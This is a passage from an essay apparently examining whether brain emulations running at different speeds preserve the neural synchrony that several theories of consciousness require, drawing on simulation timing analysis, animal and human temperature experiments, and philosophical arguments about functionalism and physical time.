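The same pauses squeeze all the spikes into a fifth of the clock time, which raises the number of chance coincidences. For unrelated neurons firing at 5 Hz and a 2 ms clock window, the chance level is 2% on a machine that runs evenly at k = 1 and 4.9% on the shared GPU.

Gradual changes of speed can hide real synchrony. If a cluster slows from k = 1/50 to k = 1/100 while the simulated neurons fire heavily, the 40 Hz rhythm falls from 0.8 to 0.4 Hz in clock time. A filter set to 0.7–0.9 Hz then lets through mostly noise, and the PLV falls even though X and Y are still locked. To avoid this, the assessor can filter the signals and find their phases in simulated time, then use the timing map to look up the clock time of each phase.

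A clock-time average gives the most weight to whatever took longest to compute, which on an event-driven simulator is often the peak of the gamma cycle. If the phase difference varies within a cycle, the phase-locking value (PLV) in clock time will differ from the one in simulated time because of the simulator's uneven speed, not because of anything in the emulated brain. Sampling at equal steps of simulated time removes this bias, but the PLV then measures synchrony in simulated time. Anyone who claims that synchrony in clock time matters has to decide whether to count periods when the machine computes nothing.

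### Neurons with different timing maps

So far X and Y have shared one timing map. In run D each neuron has its own, and Y lags X by 20.5 seconds of clock time instead of 20. This changes the phase lag from 28.8 to 29.5 degrees, but the PLV is still 1 because the lag is the same in every cycle. Even if the processor shuffled the order of the neurons at each step, the PLV would exceed 0.9999.

Counting coincidences in the same spikes can lead to the opposite conclusion. The processor computes 5,000 neurons in 5 ms, so two spikes from the same simulated step fall within 5 ms of each other in clock time only if their neurons are at most 5,000 positions apart in memory. About 1% of pairs meet this condition, and they have nothing in common except being close together in memory. A window scaled to run D's speed would be 50 seconds long and would include every pair.

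The PLV survives in run D because the processor finishes each step for all the neurons before it begins the next. Without that rule, different parts of the emulation could reach different simulated times. If X's processor ran twice as fast as Y's for a while, X's rhythm would have twice the frequency of Y's on the clock, and the ordinary PLV would be close to zero. *Capturing synchronization with complexity measure of ordinal pattern transition network* gives a more general condition for locking, that nφ₁ − mφ₂ stays constant for some whole numbers n and m. This condition would detect the locking between X and Y, with n = 1 for X and m = 2 for Y.

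X cannot stay ahead for long, however, because its processor would soon need spikes that Y's has not yet computed. X can be at most d ahead of Y, where d is the shortest delay from Y to X by any route, and the delay in the other direction limits Y's lead in the same way. At 40 Hz, each millisecond of lead shifts the phase difference on the clock by 14.4 degrees. If the lead varied evenly between −d and +d, a PLV of 1 in simulated time would become

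PLV_clock = | sin(2πfd) / (2πfd) |

on the clock. With a delay of 1 ms, this is 0.99. With a delay of 10 ms it is 0.23, and at 12.5 ms, half a cycle, it is zero. All the simulated spikes would still be correct and the simulated PLV would still be 1. Programs like NEST keep every node within the model's shortest delay, so they lose very little. A program that exploited the longer delays between distant regions, to save on communication, could wipe out their synchrony in clock time without any effect on the emulated brain's activity.

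### Living circuits at different temperatures

Living brains also change speed, because the chemical processes in neurons slow down in the cold. Biologists describe the effect with a Q10, the factor by which a rate increases when the temperature rises by 10°C. A Q10 of 1 means temperature has no effect. Temperature experiments show whether a real circuit can keep its relative timing while its absolute timing changes.

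The clearest case is the pyloric rhythm of a crab's stomach, in which three groups of neurons fire in turn to move muscles that filter food. A small cluster of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, produces the rhythm. The crab *Cancer borealis* can experience temperatures from 8 to 24°C in a single summer day. In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) removed the system of ganglia and nerves from seven crabs, kept it alive in a dish and warmed it gradually from 7 to 23°C. The rhythm sped up from 0.7 to 2.9 Hz, a Q10 of 2.32, so a cycle shrank from about 1.4 seconds to about a third of a second. The researchers also measured the phases of the cycle at which each group of neurons started and stopped firing. The Q10s of these phases lay between 0.94 and 1.04, and none differed significantly from 1. According to the review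 *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range*, the same holds in living crabs, within limits.

In clock time, the crab's rhythm behaves much like a uniformly scaled emulation, but the mechanism is different. A speed factor applies equally to every process in the model, whereas temperature changes different processes by different amounts. From 7 to 23°C, the LP neuron's input conductance (the ease with which current flows across its membrane) about doubled, while the inactivation of one of its potassium currents sped up roughly eightfold. Tang and colleagues attribute the steady phases to two currents, one that delays the neuron's firing after it has been inhibited and one that hastens it. Both get faster in the heat, so their effects stay roughly in balance.

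To see whether any set of currents would do this, Tang and colleagues took 1,270 computer models of a bursting neuron, each with a different mix of currents, and gave the opening and closing of every ion channel a Q10 of 2. Only 60.5% of the models burst at all temperatures and got steadily faster with warmth. Of those, 68.5%, or about 41% of the total, also kept the bursts at a roughly constant share of the cycle. In the real circuit, Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues blocked a single current, Ih, which hastens firing (*Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response to Temperature*, 2024). The phases shifted, some of them more at higher temperatures, and the Q10 of the rhythm's frequency fell from about 1.75 to about 1.35.

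Not every rhythm in the crab scales, either. The ganglion also drives the gastric mill, a set of teeth inside the stomach. *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* describes an experiment that warmed only this ganglion and kept the ganglia that send signals to it at their usual temperature. The gastric mill rhythm did not speed up. At 13°C and above, one neuron was active for a smaller share of the cycle and the opposing neuron for a larger share. So speeding up one part of a nervous system can disturb relative timing, which speeding up every part by the same factor cannot do.

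Songbirds are warm-blooded, and experimenters can cool a small part of the brain while the bird sings. Zebra finches sing a motif of 0.5 to 1 second, made of syllables about 100 ms long. Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, placed a small electric cooler over HVC, a region that helps control song, in ten finches. Cooling HVC on both sides lengthened the motif by a maximum of 17 to 45%, depending on the bird, but hardly changed the sounds. Over the first 6.5°C of cooling, the whole motif stretched by about 2.8% per degree and the structure within syllables by 2.9%, but the silent gaps stretched about 12% more than the syllables did.

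Long and Fee suggest that HVC neurons fire one after another like falling dominoes, and that cooling lengthens the delay between one and the next. They found no effect on the song's timing when they cooled RA, the region that receives HVC's output. Yet in anaesthetised birds, cooling RA by 10°C slowed its neurons' steady background firing by a factor of 2.5. A brain region's rhythm can evidently change frequency a good deal without altering the behaviour the region helps to produce.

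They also cooled HVC on one side only, which is the closest a living brain comes to having two regions with different timing maps. The song slowed by an intermediate amount, less evenly than before, but still sounded normal. If the two sides had run independently after the start of each motif, they would have been more than a syllable apart by its end, which would have disrupted the song. Long and Fee propose that feedback from RA realigns the two sides as each syllable ends, much as the nodes of a computing cluster wait for each other before the next step.

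Temperature also alters song in ordinary life. When a male finch meets a female, his brain warms over the next few minutes, and *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo* reports that his song speeds up with it. But proportional stretching has limits. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports that in seven canaries, cooling HVC by up to 5°C stretched the song, but further cooling broke many syllables into shorter pieces.

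### Temperature and timing in people

In people, the results vary much more. For *Functional Segregation of Cortical Regions Underlying Speech Timing and Articulation* (2016), Long, Katlowitz and colleagues cooled patches of cortex by about 6.6°C in 16 patients who were awake during brain surgery and reciting numbers or the days of the week. Cooling stretched some part of the speech at 10 of the 39 sites in the timing analysis and compressed it at 6, with one site apparently showing both effects. Cooling the other 24 sites had no significant effect on timing.

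Markand, Warren and colleagues (1990) stimulated a nerve at the wrist in 14 adults whom surgeons cooled from 37 to 20°C for heart operations. They timed three peaks in the electrical response as the signal travelled to the brain, called N10, P14 and N19 for their usual arrival times of roughly 10, 14 and 19 ms. For each degree of cooling, the peaks came 0.61, 1.15 and 1.56 ms later. If those rates held down to 20°C, the peaks would arrive at about 20, 34 and 46 ms, and the pathway would keep only part of its relative timing. P14 would still take 74% as long as N19 to arrive, as it does at normal temperature, but N10, which arises before the signal reaches the brain, would fall from 53% to 45%.

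Evidence on the frequency of human brain rhythms is harder to interpret. In the fever study, van den Boogaard and colleagues injected 15 healthy men with a bacterial toxin that raised their temperature by 1.4°C. The peak frequency of the EEG at the back of the head rose, as it would if warmth sped up the rhythm. But it rose most in the men with the most cortisol, a stress hormone, and the researchers interpret the change as greater alertness. *Effects of passive heat stress and recovery on human cognitive function* (Nakata, Kakigi and Shibasaki, 2021) found that people reacted faster after a heated suit had warmed them by about 1.2°C, which might also be due to either faster neurons or arousal. At higher temperatures, EEG frequency has been seen to fall instead. *Persistence of EEG Activity with Prolonged Induced Hyperthermic Fever*, by Reilly, Barlogie and colleagues, reports a drop in the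 dominant frequency when doctors deliberately raised patients' temperatures to between 41.5 and 42.2°C on ten occasions.

Many EEG studies report the power in fixed frequency bands, which cannot by itself distinguish a slower rhythm from a weaker one. If cooling from 37 to 32°C slowed the human brain with the same Q10 as the crab's, a 40 Hz rhythm would drop to about 26 Hz, and its power would move from the gamma band to the beta band. *The neurophysiological effect of mild hypothermia in gyrencephalic brains* reports that in animals with folded brains, kept at about 32°C, power in the gamma, beta and alpha bands collapsed while the slowest band remained strong. The fast rhythms therefore seem to have faded and not merely slowed. Temperature may not fully explain this, because the animals had suffered a stroke in the other half of the brain and the collapse began hours after the cooling.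 *The human burst suppression electroencephalogram of deep hypothermia* reports that in eleven surgical patients cooled much further, the EEG broke into bursts whose mix of frequencies stayed constant as the temperature fell.

The crab and the finch show that a circuit can keep working when its delays change, as long as they change roughly in proportion. In an emulation, the speed factor guarantees proportional change. These experiments don't test whether experience depends on the milliseconds themselves. The crab's ganglion was in a dish, song tempo doesn't measure what a finch experiences, and the patients who could speak had only a small patch of cortex cooled. The changes in speed were also much smaller. The crab's rhythm changed fourfold and the finches' song slowed by less than a third, while run B is a thousand times faster than a brain. The temperature data therefore don't contradict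 the view that consciousness tolerates a gamma cycle of 15 or 40 ms but not one of 25 microseconds. An emulation could cover that range, but asking the emulated person wouldn't settle the question, because the simulated spikes, and therefore the answers, are identical in all five runs.

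## Deciding whether a theory needs relative or absolute timing

Runs B and C change every duration in the emulated brain but keep every phase relation. Both runs can therefore be compatible with a theory that requires only relative timing, meaning ratios and phases among the brain's own events. One or both may be incompatible with a theory that requires absolute timing, meaning durations in physical seconds. To tell which kind a theory requires, an assessor has to ask what role milliseconds play in it, and whether they would fail to play that role if everything else in the brain changed speed too.

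### The milliseconds in each theory

In Crick and Koch's theory, a shared rhythm near 40 Hz marks which active neurons belong to the same object and then activates working memory. The marking depends on phase, because the neurons have to fire in step with one another and out of step with the rest. Working memory is activated when their spikes affect the neurons that hold it, and those neurons speed up or slow down with the rest of the brain. Neither function requires a cycle of exactly 25 ms, and the range that Crick and Koch think most likely, 40 to 70 Hz, already includes cycles from about 14 to 25 ms. Their figure of 50 to 250 ms for something simple to become conscious is a rough estimate of how long this takes in people, and it would double in a brain that ran at half speed.

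Engel and Singer's theory needs finer timing, which they think helps to select the assemblies (groups of neurons active together) that enter awareness. *Multimodal Integration and Phenomenal Spatiotemporal Binding* explains that the brain would need to select because only a fraction of its processing becomes conscious. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* describes a scheme in which neurons that represent features of one object fire together, while neurons for different objects fire at unrelated times, so one network can represent several objects at once. The number of objects it can keep apart depends on the ratio of the cycle's length to the window within which spikes count as simultaneous. If the window is a fifth of a cycle, five groups can fire in turn, whether the cycle lasts 25 ms or 25 microseconds. If the window were fixed at 5 ms of clock time, the scheme would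 fail in run B because every pair of neurons would count as bound.

Tononi and Edelman define their dynamic core as a cluster whose members interact far more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. Changing the speed of all the interactions equally doesn't change their relative strength. The theory also requires signals passing back and forth to integrate the core within a few hundred milliseconds. In run C, 300 ms of simulated time takes 15 seconds of clock time, but each signal also takes 50 times as long to arrive, so the same number of exchanges fits in.

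Varela's theory is the hardest to interpret this way because it explains the duration of the felt present by another duration, a period of synchrony lasting about a second. If the length of the felt present depends on how many neural events it contains, a simulated second is enough. If it depends on physical time, the felt present in run B lasts a millisecond.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, classes Crick and Koch's theory and the dynamic core theory among those that emphasize the brain's dynamics more than its computations. He adds that such theories generally leave open whether the same dynamics in another material would be conscious. They also leave open whether the speed of the dynamics matters. The table shows what would follow if a theory required timing in physical seconds.

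| Theory | Time in the theory | Run B, clock time | Run C, clock time | Result if the time is absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch | A rhythm of 40–70 Hz | 40,000 Hz | 0.8 Hz | Both runs fail |
| Engel and Singer | Spikes within a few milliseconds | 2 microseconds apart | 100 ms apart | C fails; B passes, but so would unrelated neurons |
| Tononi and Edelman | Integration within, say, 300 ms | 0.3 ms | 15 seconds | C fails, B passes |
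| Varela | Synchrony for about a second | 1 ms | 50 seconds | Both runs fail |

If a theory sets a maximum duration in clock time, it rules out only emulations that run too slowly, but if it requires a frequency band in clock time, it also rules out those that run too fast. Anyone who rejects an emulation for "the wrong timing" should therefore say which kind of requirement it breaks.

### Synchrony and the neurons that receive it

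The main argument for relative timing starts from the effect of synchrony on receiving neurons. A neuron's voltage leaks away between inputs, so two spikes that arrive close together can make it fire when the same two spikes further apart would not. Synchrony therefore matters to the rest of the brain because neurons detect coincidences, and how close together spikes must arrive to count as coincident depends on how fast the receiving neuron's voltage leaks.

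The simple neurons of the cortical microcircuit model make this exact. Suppose that each input raises the voltage by an amount a, that the voltage decays with time constant τ, and that the second input arrives δ after the first. The highest voltage the neuron reaches is

V = a(1 + exp(−δ/τ))

V depends on the lag only through its ratio to τ. With τ = 20 ms and the 2 ms lag between X and Y, V is 1.90a. If the neuron's threshold is 1.8a, it fires, as it would for any lag up to about 4.5 ms. In run B, the lag is 2 microseconds of clock time and τ is 20 microseconds. In run C, they are 100 ms and one second. The ratio is the same in every run, so the voltage reaches 1.90a and the neuron fires each time.

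Brain recordings support the idea that the receiving neuron sets the time window. In *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and “reader” neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics*, Pompili, Todorova and colleagues (2025) recorded from the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala of four rats. Using activity during sleep, they looked for groups of neurons in one region that repeatedly fired together, and for "reader" neurons in the other region that fired 10 to 30 ms later more often than expected by chance. They found 347 such pairings from cortex to amygdala and 502 in the other direction.

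Pompili and colleagues tested whether a reader responds only to the number of spikes it receives. They compared moments when two members of a group fired once each with moments when one member fired twice. The readers responded more strongly to the two different neurons, but only when the spikes came less than about 25 ms apart. The researchers point out that this window matches the time over which a neuron's membrane integrates its inputs, the best interval for strengthening a synapse, and the length of a gamma cycle. *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis* gives 10 to 30 ms for the membrane's integration time in the waking cortex. All of these are processes inside the brain, so an emulation that includes them will scale them together.

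Pompili and colleagues quote György Buzsáki's view that an assembly can be defined only from the point of view of the receiver that reads it. *Gamma Synchronization Influences Map Formation Time in a Topological Model* applies this idea in a model of spatial learning, describing each receiver by a single number, the length of the window in which it collects inputs. If Buzsáki is right, the question of whether X and Y are synchronous in milliseconds is incomplete unless it specifies a receiver. In runs B and C, the receivers are part of the same emulation as X and Y.

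The argument extends beyond the four synchrony theories. *How a (sub)Cellular Coincidence Detection Mechanism Featuring Layer-5 Pyramidal Cells* lists several other models of conscious perception that rely on mechanisms inside cells, including those of Rodolfo Llinás and Matthew Larkum, and presents coincidence detection as their shared mechanism. However, the argument assumes that synchrony contributes to consciousness through its effects on other neurons. Someone who believes that synchronous firing is itself the physical basis of experience, whatever its effects, can accept all the evidence about readers and still require absolute timing in milliseconds. The rat experiment doesn't settle this disagreement, because it measured communication between neurons and not awareness. It is also unclear whether a processor that adds two numbers at different clock times has detected a coincidence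 at all, since that depends on whether the synchrony must occur physically in the hardware.

### Whether functional organisation includes speed

The philosopher David Chalmers gives a more general reason to think that speed doesn't matter. In "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995), he argues that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious one, in enough detail, has the same kind of experience. He specifies an organisation by listing the system's components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs. The list doesn't include durations, so if these details fully specify an organisation, all five runs have the same organisation.

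In his best-known argument for the principle, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If experience depended on living neurons, it would have to fade or vanish at some point while the person went on describing it as vivid, which Chalmers finds implausible.

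The story as told doesn't vary the speed, because every chip has to keep pace with the living neurons around it, so it ends with a silicon brain at k = 1. To reach run B, we have to continue the series by speeding up the silicon brain and its simulated surroundings by 1% at a time. After 695 steps k passes 1,000, and no step has altered any simulated spike. Someone who thinks that run A is conscious and run B is not must say that experience fades or stops somewhere along the way, while the person's reports stay the same, word for word.

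That is uncomfortable, but it doesn't refute absolute timing. Seth reports Ned Block's objection that the replacement argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, replacing the material would change consciousness, and the person might not notice, since experience can change without the person experiencing the change. The same applies to speed, since the person's reports would be the same either way.

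Seth also reports Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection that no chip would behave exactly like a neuron. Metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine-grained timing all affect what neurons do, so the person's behaviour would change during the replacement, and we would not have to conclude that consciousness stayed the same. This is a good reason to doubt that a particular model is accurate enough to be an emulation, but not a reason to prefer one speed to another, because runs of the same model contain the same errors.

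A functionalist could also deny that Chalmers's list is complete. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) separates theories that implicitly rely on computational functionalism from functionalist theories that reject its strict form. On the latter theories, consciousness depends on what a system does, and doing something in a second may differ from doing it in a minute. Seth includes "fine-grained timing relations" among the functions that may lie outside computation in Alan Turing's sense, where only the order of steps counts. But a timing relation can be a ratio, and speeding up or slowing down every process by the same factor preserves ratios. A functionalist who claims that consciousness needs absolute timing therefore has to argue separately that it depends on the durations themselves.

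One such argument is based on behaviour. If the person in run B were connected to a loudspeaker, they would finish a three-second sentence in 3 ms. If organisation includes the timing of a system's responses to the outside world, measured in outside seconds, runs A and B are organised differently and Chalmers's principle doesn't apply. If it includes only responses to the simulated surroundings, the two runs are organised alike.

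### Minds that seem too slow or too fast

Many people find it hard to believe in a mind whose gamma cycle takes over four minutes, as in run D. A thought experiment in Block's "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978) may draw on the same intuition. Block imagines that the people of China each play the part of one neuron, communicate by radio and together control an artificial body for an hour. Most readers feel that the nation as a whole would experience nothing. Campero and colleagues ask whether the lesson is that no system engineered to compute can be conscious, or only that the spacing and timing of the parts must meet some constraint.

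Suppose each citizen takes one second to do what a neuron does in a millisecond. Then k is 1/1000, and Block's hour contains 3.6 seconds of mental life. An observer looking for signs of a mind would see hardly anything happen, which could explain some of the intuition that the nation feels nothing. To test how much, we can imagine the same citizens working a thousand times faster. Anyone who still has the intuition must have been responding to something else, such as the size of the system or the fact that its parts have minds of their own.

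Slowness also depends on the observer's own speed. To the person in run B, a living brain runs at a thousandth of normal speed, as slow as the population of China acting as a brain would seem to us. A 25 ms cycle in a visitor's brain would take 25 seconds of that person's time. If seeming too slow were evidence against consciousness, the emulated person would have the same evidence that the visitor isn't conscious.

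In "Fast Thinking" (1987), Daniel Dennett replies to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Dennett argues that speed is essential to intelligence in practice, because a system that can't work out what is happening in time to act on it isn't intelligent in any useful way, however complex it is. By this standard, run C would fail in our world but succeed in simulated surroundings that changed 50 times more slowly, because Dennett requires only enough speed for the environment. His argument is also about intelligence, and a person can be conscious without being able to keep up.

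Paul and Patricia Churchland answer Searle in another way with the luminous room, a thought experiment in their 1990 article "Could a Machine Think?". They imagine a critic of James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic moves a bar magnet back and forth in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that electromagnetism cannot produce it. The moving magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but they are far too weak and too low in frequency to see. A hand might move the magnet a few times per second, while visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times per second. So our failure to see any sign of a mind in a drastically slowed process is poor evidence that no mind is there.

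A defender of absolute timing can also use the luminous room example. Electromagnetic waves at a few hertz aren't visible, and perhaps consciousness, like visible light, occupies a particular frequency band. However, which band is visible depends on the receptors in the eye, and an animal with different receptors sees a different band. A fixed band for consciousness would likewise require a receiver that stays the same when the whole brain changes speed, and the luminous room doesn't include one.

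Very fast runs raise the opposite doubt, which is whether anything could be felt in so little clock time. A second of experience in run B takes one millisecond on the clock, about as long as a single spike in a living brain, but that millisecond holds 40 gamma cycles. A millisecond is short for us because few of our neural events fit into it.

### Deadlines in a game of Pac-Man

In *Computing in the nick of time*, Ritchie and Klein argue from computer science that timing can be part of what a machine computes. They base the argument on the version of *Pac-Man* for the Atari 2600, a home games console. Pac-Man eats round dots in the original arcade game, but on the Atari he eats rectangles because of the console's timing.

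The console had no dedicated video memory, so the program had to draw the dots as part of the background, like the walls of the maze. The graphics chip produced backgrounds with matching left and right halves, but players eat the dots unevenly. For each line of the picture, the program therefore had to load the left half's pattern before the television's electron beam began the line, then replace it with the right half's before the beam reached the middle. The beam drew a line every 63.6 microseconds, whether or not the program had finished. With so little time and a slow processor, the programmers could only draw the dots as rectangles.

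A program that worked out the correct picture a little late would have ruined the game. Ritchie and Klein conclude that meeting the deadline was part of the task, not just a desirable feature of how the console performed it. Engineers call this real-time computing and distinguish three kinds of deadline. Missing a hard deadline means the whole system has failed. A result that misses a firm deadline is useless, but an occasional miss is acceptable. A result that misses a soft deadline gradually loses value.

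Ritchie and Klein reply to eight objections. One is that real-time systems are unusual, and they answer that such systems are everywhere. Even internet routers have to coordinate their timing with other machines. An explanation of how the Atari played the game would leave out what needed explaining if it treated timing as a detail of implementation, as some philosophers would. Real-time computing also doesn't just mean fast computing, since the Atari could change the pattern too early as well as too late. Computational complexity theory doesn't cover this kind of timing either, because it studies how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem and ignores when each step happens.

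A cleverer objection is that the problem of computing an answer A can be recast as computing the pair (A, T), where T is the time the answer is due. The new problem looks as timeless as the old one. Ritchie and Klein answer that knowing when something is due doesn't explain how a machine reliably does it then. Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because engineers also care about cost, size and looks. But an ugly, expensive adding machine can still add correctly, whereas a landing system that finishes its calculations after the aircraft has touched down has failed at its task.

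These replies make a good case that some computing depends on physical time. What this means for an emulation depends on where the deadlines come from. Ritchie and Klein attribute them to the computer's own limits and to the other systems it interfaces with. If the console, the television and the player all ran a thousand times faster, each line would take 63.6 nanoseconds and the same program would draw the same rectangles. The deadline is absolute in practice because a real television doesn't speed up with the console.

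Ritchie and Klein suggest that the brain, too, may be a computing system with real-time deadlines. Its equivalents of the television are muscles, falling objects and other people's voices. In run B, these are all simulated and sped up a thousand times along with the brain, so the emulated brain still has deadlines and meets them.

To reject run B, someone would have to add that a conscious system must meet the deadlines of the physical world outside. Dreams count against this requirement. Crick and Koch think that a limited form of consciousness often occurs in REM sleep, the stage associated with dreaming, when a person interacts very little with their surroundings. Ritchie and Klein don't propose this requirement for consciousness, since their subject is how to explain computation.

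### Seth's argument from physical time

Seth raises a broader objection to digital consciousness in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. An algorithm specifies only the order of its steps, so it remains the same algorithm whether a microsecond or a million years passes between them. A living brain, however, must constantly work against decay, which ties its activity to continuous physical time. Seth adds that experience flows rather than jumping from one state to the next, so describing it as ordered steps leaves out something essential.

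He is right about algorithms in general, but an emulation preserves more than order. In its equations, a spike that arrives 10 ms after another has a different effect from one that arrives 2 ms after it, because the receiving neuron's voltage has decayed further by then. The model therefore fixes the ratios between all its durations and leaves open only how long a simulated second takes on the clock.

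The point about decay is strong for living brains, because slowing a person's thoughts to a fiftieth of their speed wouldn't cut their neurons' need for oxygen to a fiftieth. In a computer, resisting decay physically means keeping ones and zeros from changing by accident, which, as Seth notes, takes a good deal of energy. This process is unrelated to the rhythms in the model. Brains and digital computers differ in this way at any speed, so running the emulation at k = 1 wouldn't remove the difference.

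Continuity and correct timing in milliseconds can favour different runs. Suppose run A uses a digital machine. Its gamma cycle lasts 25 ms of clock time, but its neurons advance in steps. Run B's cycle is a thousand times too short, but the voltages on its analogue chip change continuously. Someone persuaded by Seth's claim that experience flows should prefer run B, while someone who thinks the milliseconds matter should prefer run A. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems, and an analogue chip can also change continuously. Seth's wider case is that consciousness depends on being alive, and changing an emulation's speed cannot make it alive.

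Campero and colleagues classify objections to digital consciousness by the level at which they apply and how much they rule out. They place the objection about physical time at the level of algorithms, along with objections about parallel processing, and give it the lowest of three degrees of force. This means it challenges computational functionalism as people usually state it but still allows that a digital system could be conscious.

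They also compare a computer running an algorithm with a description of the same algorithm written on a wall. The description preserves the order of every step, yet few people would expect the wall to be conscious. So most of us already think the steps have to happen in time. This requirement is much weaker than absolute timing, because the steps can happen one after another at any speed.

For an emulation, requiring absolute timing means restricting k. Someone who holds this view should be able to name a range of acceptable speeds and explain what goes wrong outside it. Neither Seth nor Ritchie and Klein propose a range. The best reason for one would be a physical process whose speed stays the same however fast the model runs. On some theories that appeal to electromagnetic fields or quantum events, consciousness depends on such a process.

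### Connecting a run to the outside world

Speed matters on every theory once an emulation interacts with something that doesn't speed up or slow down with it. Suppose an operator connects a microphone to each run and passes the sound straight to the emulated ears. The table shows how long two everyday events last for the emulated person.

| Run | A spoken syllable (200 ms) | Gamma cycles during the syllable | A fall from 1 metre (0.45 seconds) |
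|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 ms | 8 | 0.45 seconds |
| B | 200 seconds | 8,000 | 7.5 minutes |
| C | 4 ms | 0.16 | 9 ms |
| D | 20 microseconds | 0.0008 | 45 microseconds |

Neither the person in run B nor the person in run C could understand speech. In run B, a syllable lasts more than three minutes, and a voice at 120 Hz becomes a pressure change that repeats every eight seconds, far too slow to hear. In run C, a syllable lasts a fraction of a gamma cycle, and the same voice rises to 6,000 Hz.

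Suppose the operator gives run C a camera instead, and a visitor shows it a face. This changes the simulated spikes, which until now have been the same in every run. In the experiment by Varela's group, distant brain regions became phase-locked 200 to 260 ms after a picture appeared. In run C, that is 10 to 13 seconds of clock time, so if the visitor leaves after five seconds, the synchrony never develops. Run C would then show less evidence of consciousness than run A, even under a theory that requires only relative timing.

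The operator can solve part of the problem by recording the input and playing it into the emulation at the right speed. A three-second sentence would take 3 ms to play into run B and two and a half minutes to play into run C, and both emulated people would hear it normally. Conversation is harder. If the visitor takes a second to answer, the person in run B experiences a wait of almost 17 minutes. If the person in run C takes what feels to them like a second to think, the visitor waits 50 seconds.

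No recording can help an emulation that controls a robot. If the robot loses its balance, run C has about 9 ms of simulated time to react before it hits the ground, and signals in a human nervous system take longer than that to reach the leg muscles. Run B has plenty of time to react, but the robot's limbs cannot move a thousand times faster than a person's. Building a body to suit the emulation isn't realistic either, because the time a body takes to topple grows with the square root of its height. A body matched to run B would have to be a millionth of normal height, less than two thousandths of a millimetre, and one matched to run C would have to be over four kilometres tall.

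Living tissue imposes the tightest deadlines. If a living neuron with the 20 ms time constant and 1.8a threshold used earlier receives spikes from X and Y, it reaches 1.90a and fires in run A with smooth timing. In run C, the spikes arrive 100 ms apart and it reaches only 1.01a. In run B, if X and Y each fire once per cycle, about 1,600 spikes arrive within one time constant, too many for the neuron's response to depend on whether X and Y are synchronised. The synchrony affects this neuron as it would in a brain only in run A.

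Running at k = 1 on average isn't enough. In one cycle out of five on the shared GPU described earlier, Y's spike comes 8.4 ms after X's instead of 0.4 ms, so the living neuron reaches only 1.66a and misses the coincidence. For a microphone, the same delay would be harmless as long as the program recorded when each sound arrived. That record may need to be precise. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* cites research reporting that people are sensitive to timing differences as small as 150 microseconds, and a simulator with 1 ms steps would lose differences that small.

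In engineering terms, a step that stops a robot from falling has a hard deadline, a spike sent to living tissue has a firm one, and a reply in conversation has a soft one. Small errors in speed matter less than irregular timing. At k = 0.99 with live sound, the emulated person hears everything 1% too fast and slightly too high, which most people would barely notice. If the operator corrects this by storing the sound and playing it at the right speed, the emulation falls behind by another 0.6 seconds each minute.

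An emulation that lives entirely in a simulated world has none of these deadlines. Its operator could run it at k = 1000 most of the time and slow it to k = 1 whenever a visitor wanted to talk. If relative timing matters, the emulated person is conscious throughout. If consciousness needs a gamma cycle of about 25 ms of clock time, the person is conscious only during the visits, but will still tell the visitor about everything that happened in between.

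## Judging whether the synchrony must happen in the hardware

Run C and run D can both satisfy a theory that requires only relative timing, even though C's processors work in parallel and D's single processor never computes two neurons at once. One could still object that the parts of an experience must physically overlap in time. Bennett's *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (2026) makes this requirement precise and tentatively argues that consciousness depends on it.

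### A conscious moment as a conjunction

A person who recognises a face sees its shape and colouring and knows whose it is, apparently all at once. Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, models such a moment as a conjunction, a list of ingredients joined by "and". Each ingredient is a condition, such as "region X is active", that a physical system either meets or doesn't meet at a given time. Formally, he represents each ingredient as the set of the system's possible states in which it holds. The conjunction holds in the states that belong to all of these sets.

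People describe experiences in terms of faces and colours, and hardware in terms of voltages and bits. Bennett's Stack Theory describes a system in layers, and he proves that one can translate a conjunction from a higher layer to the lowest without changing the states in which it is true. He calls this "grounding". The proof shows that a translation exists within the framework, but it doesn't identify which physical conditions make up the experience of a face.

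Because a felt moment seems to last a short time, Bennett considers a window of successive states and distinguishes two conditions on it:

- Occurrence: for every ingredient, the window contains a state in which that ingredient holds.
- Co-instantiation: the window contains a state in which every ingredient holds.

Co-instantiation implies occurrence, since a state with all the ingredients has each of them. Bennett proves that the reverse fails with just three states, a, b and c. Ingredient p holds in a and c, and ingredient q holds in b and c. In the running example, X alone would be active in a, Y alone in b, and both in c. A system that goes from a to b has each ingredient at some point but never both at once, because it never enters c. Occurrence and co-instantiation are equivalent if the window has only one state or the moment has only one ingredient.

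It is an open question which condition an experience has to meet, and Bennett states two rival postulates. Under Chord, whenever someone experiences a moment, all its grounded ingredients occur together in at least one state within the window, like the notes of a chord. Under Arpeggio, each ingredient must occur somewhere in the window, but for some experienced moments no single state contains them all.

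Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, stress that Arpeggio is a different claim about experience, not a weaker version of Chord. Chord rules out exactly the moments that exist under Arpeggio. Each postulate is only a necessary condition for experience, so a run that meets it could still lack experience for some other reason.

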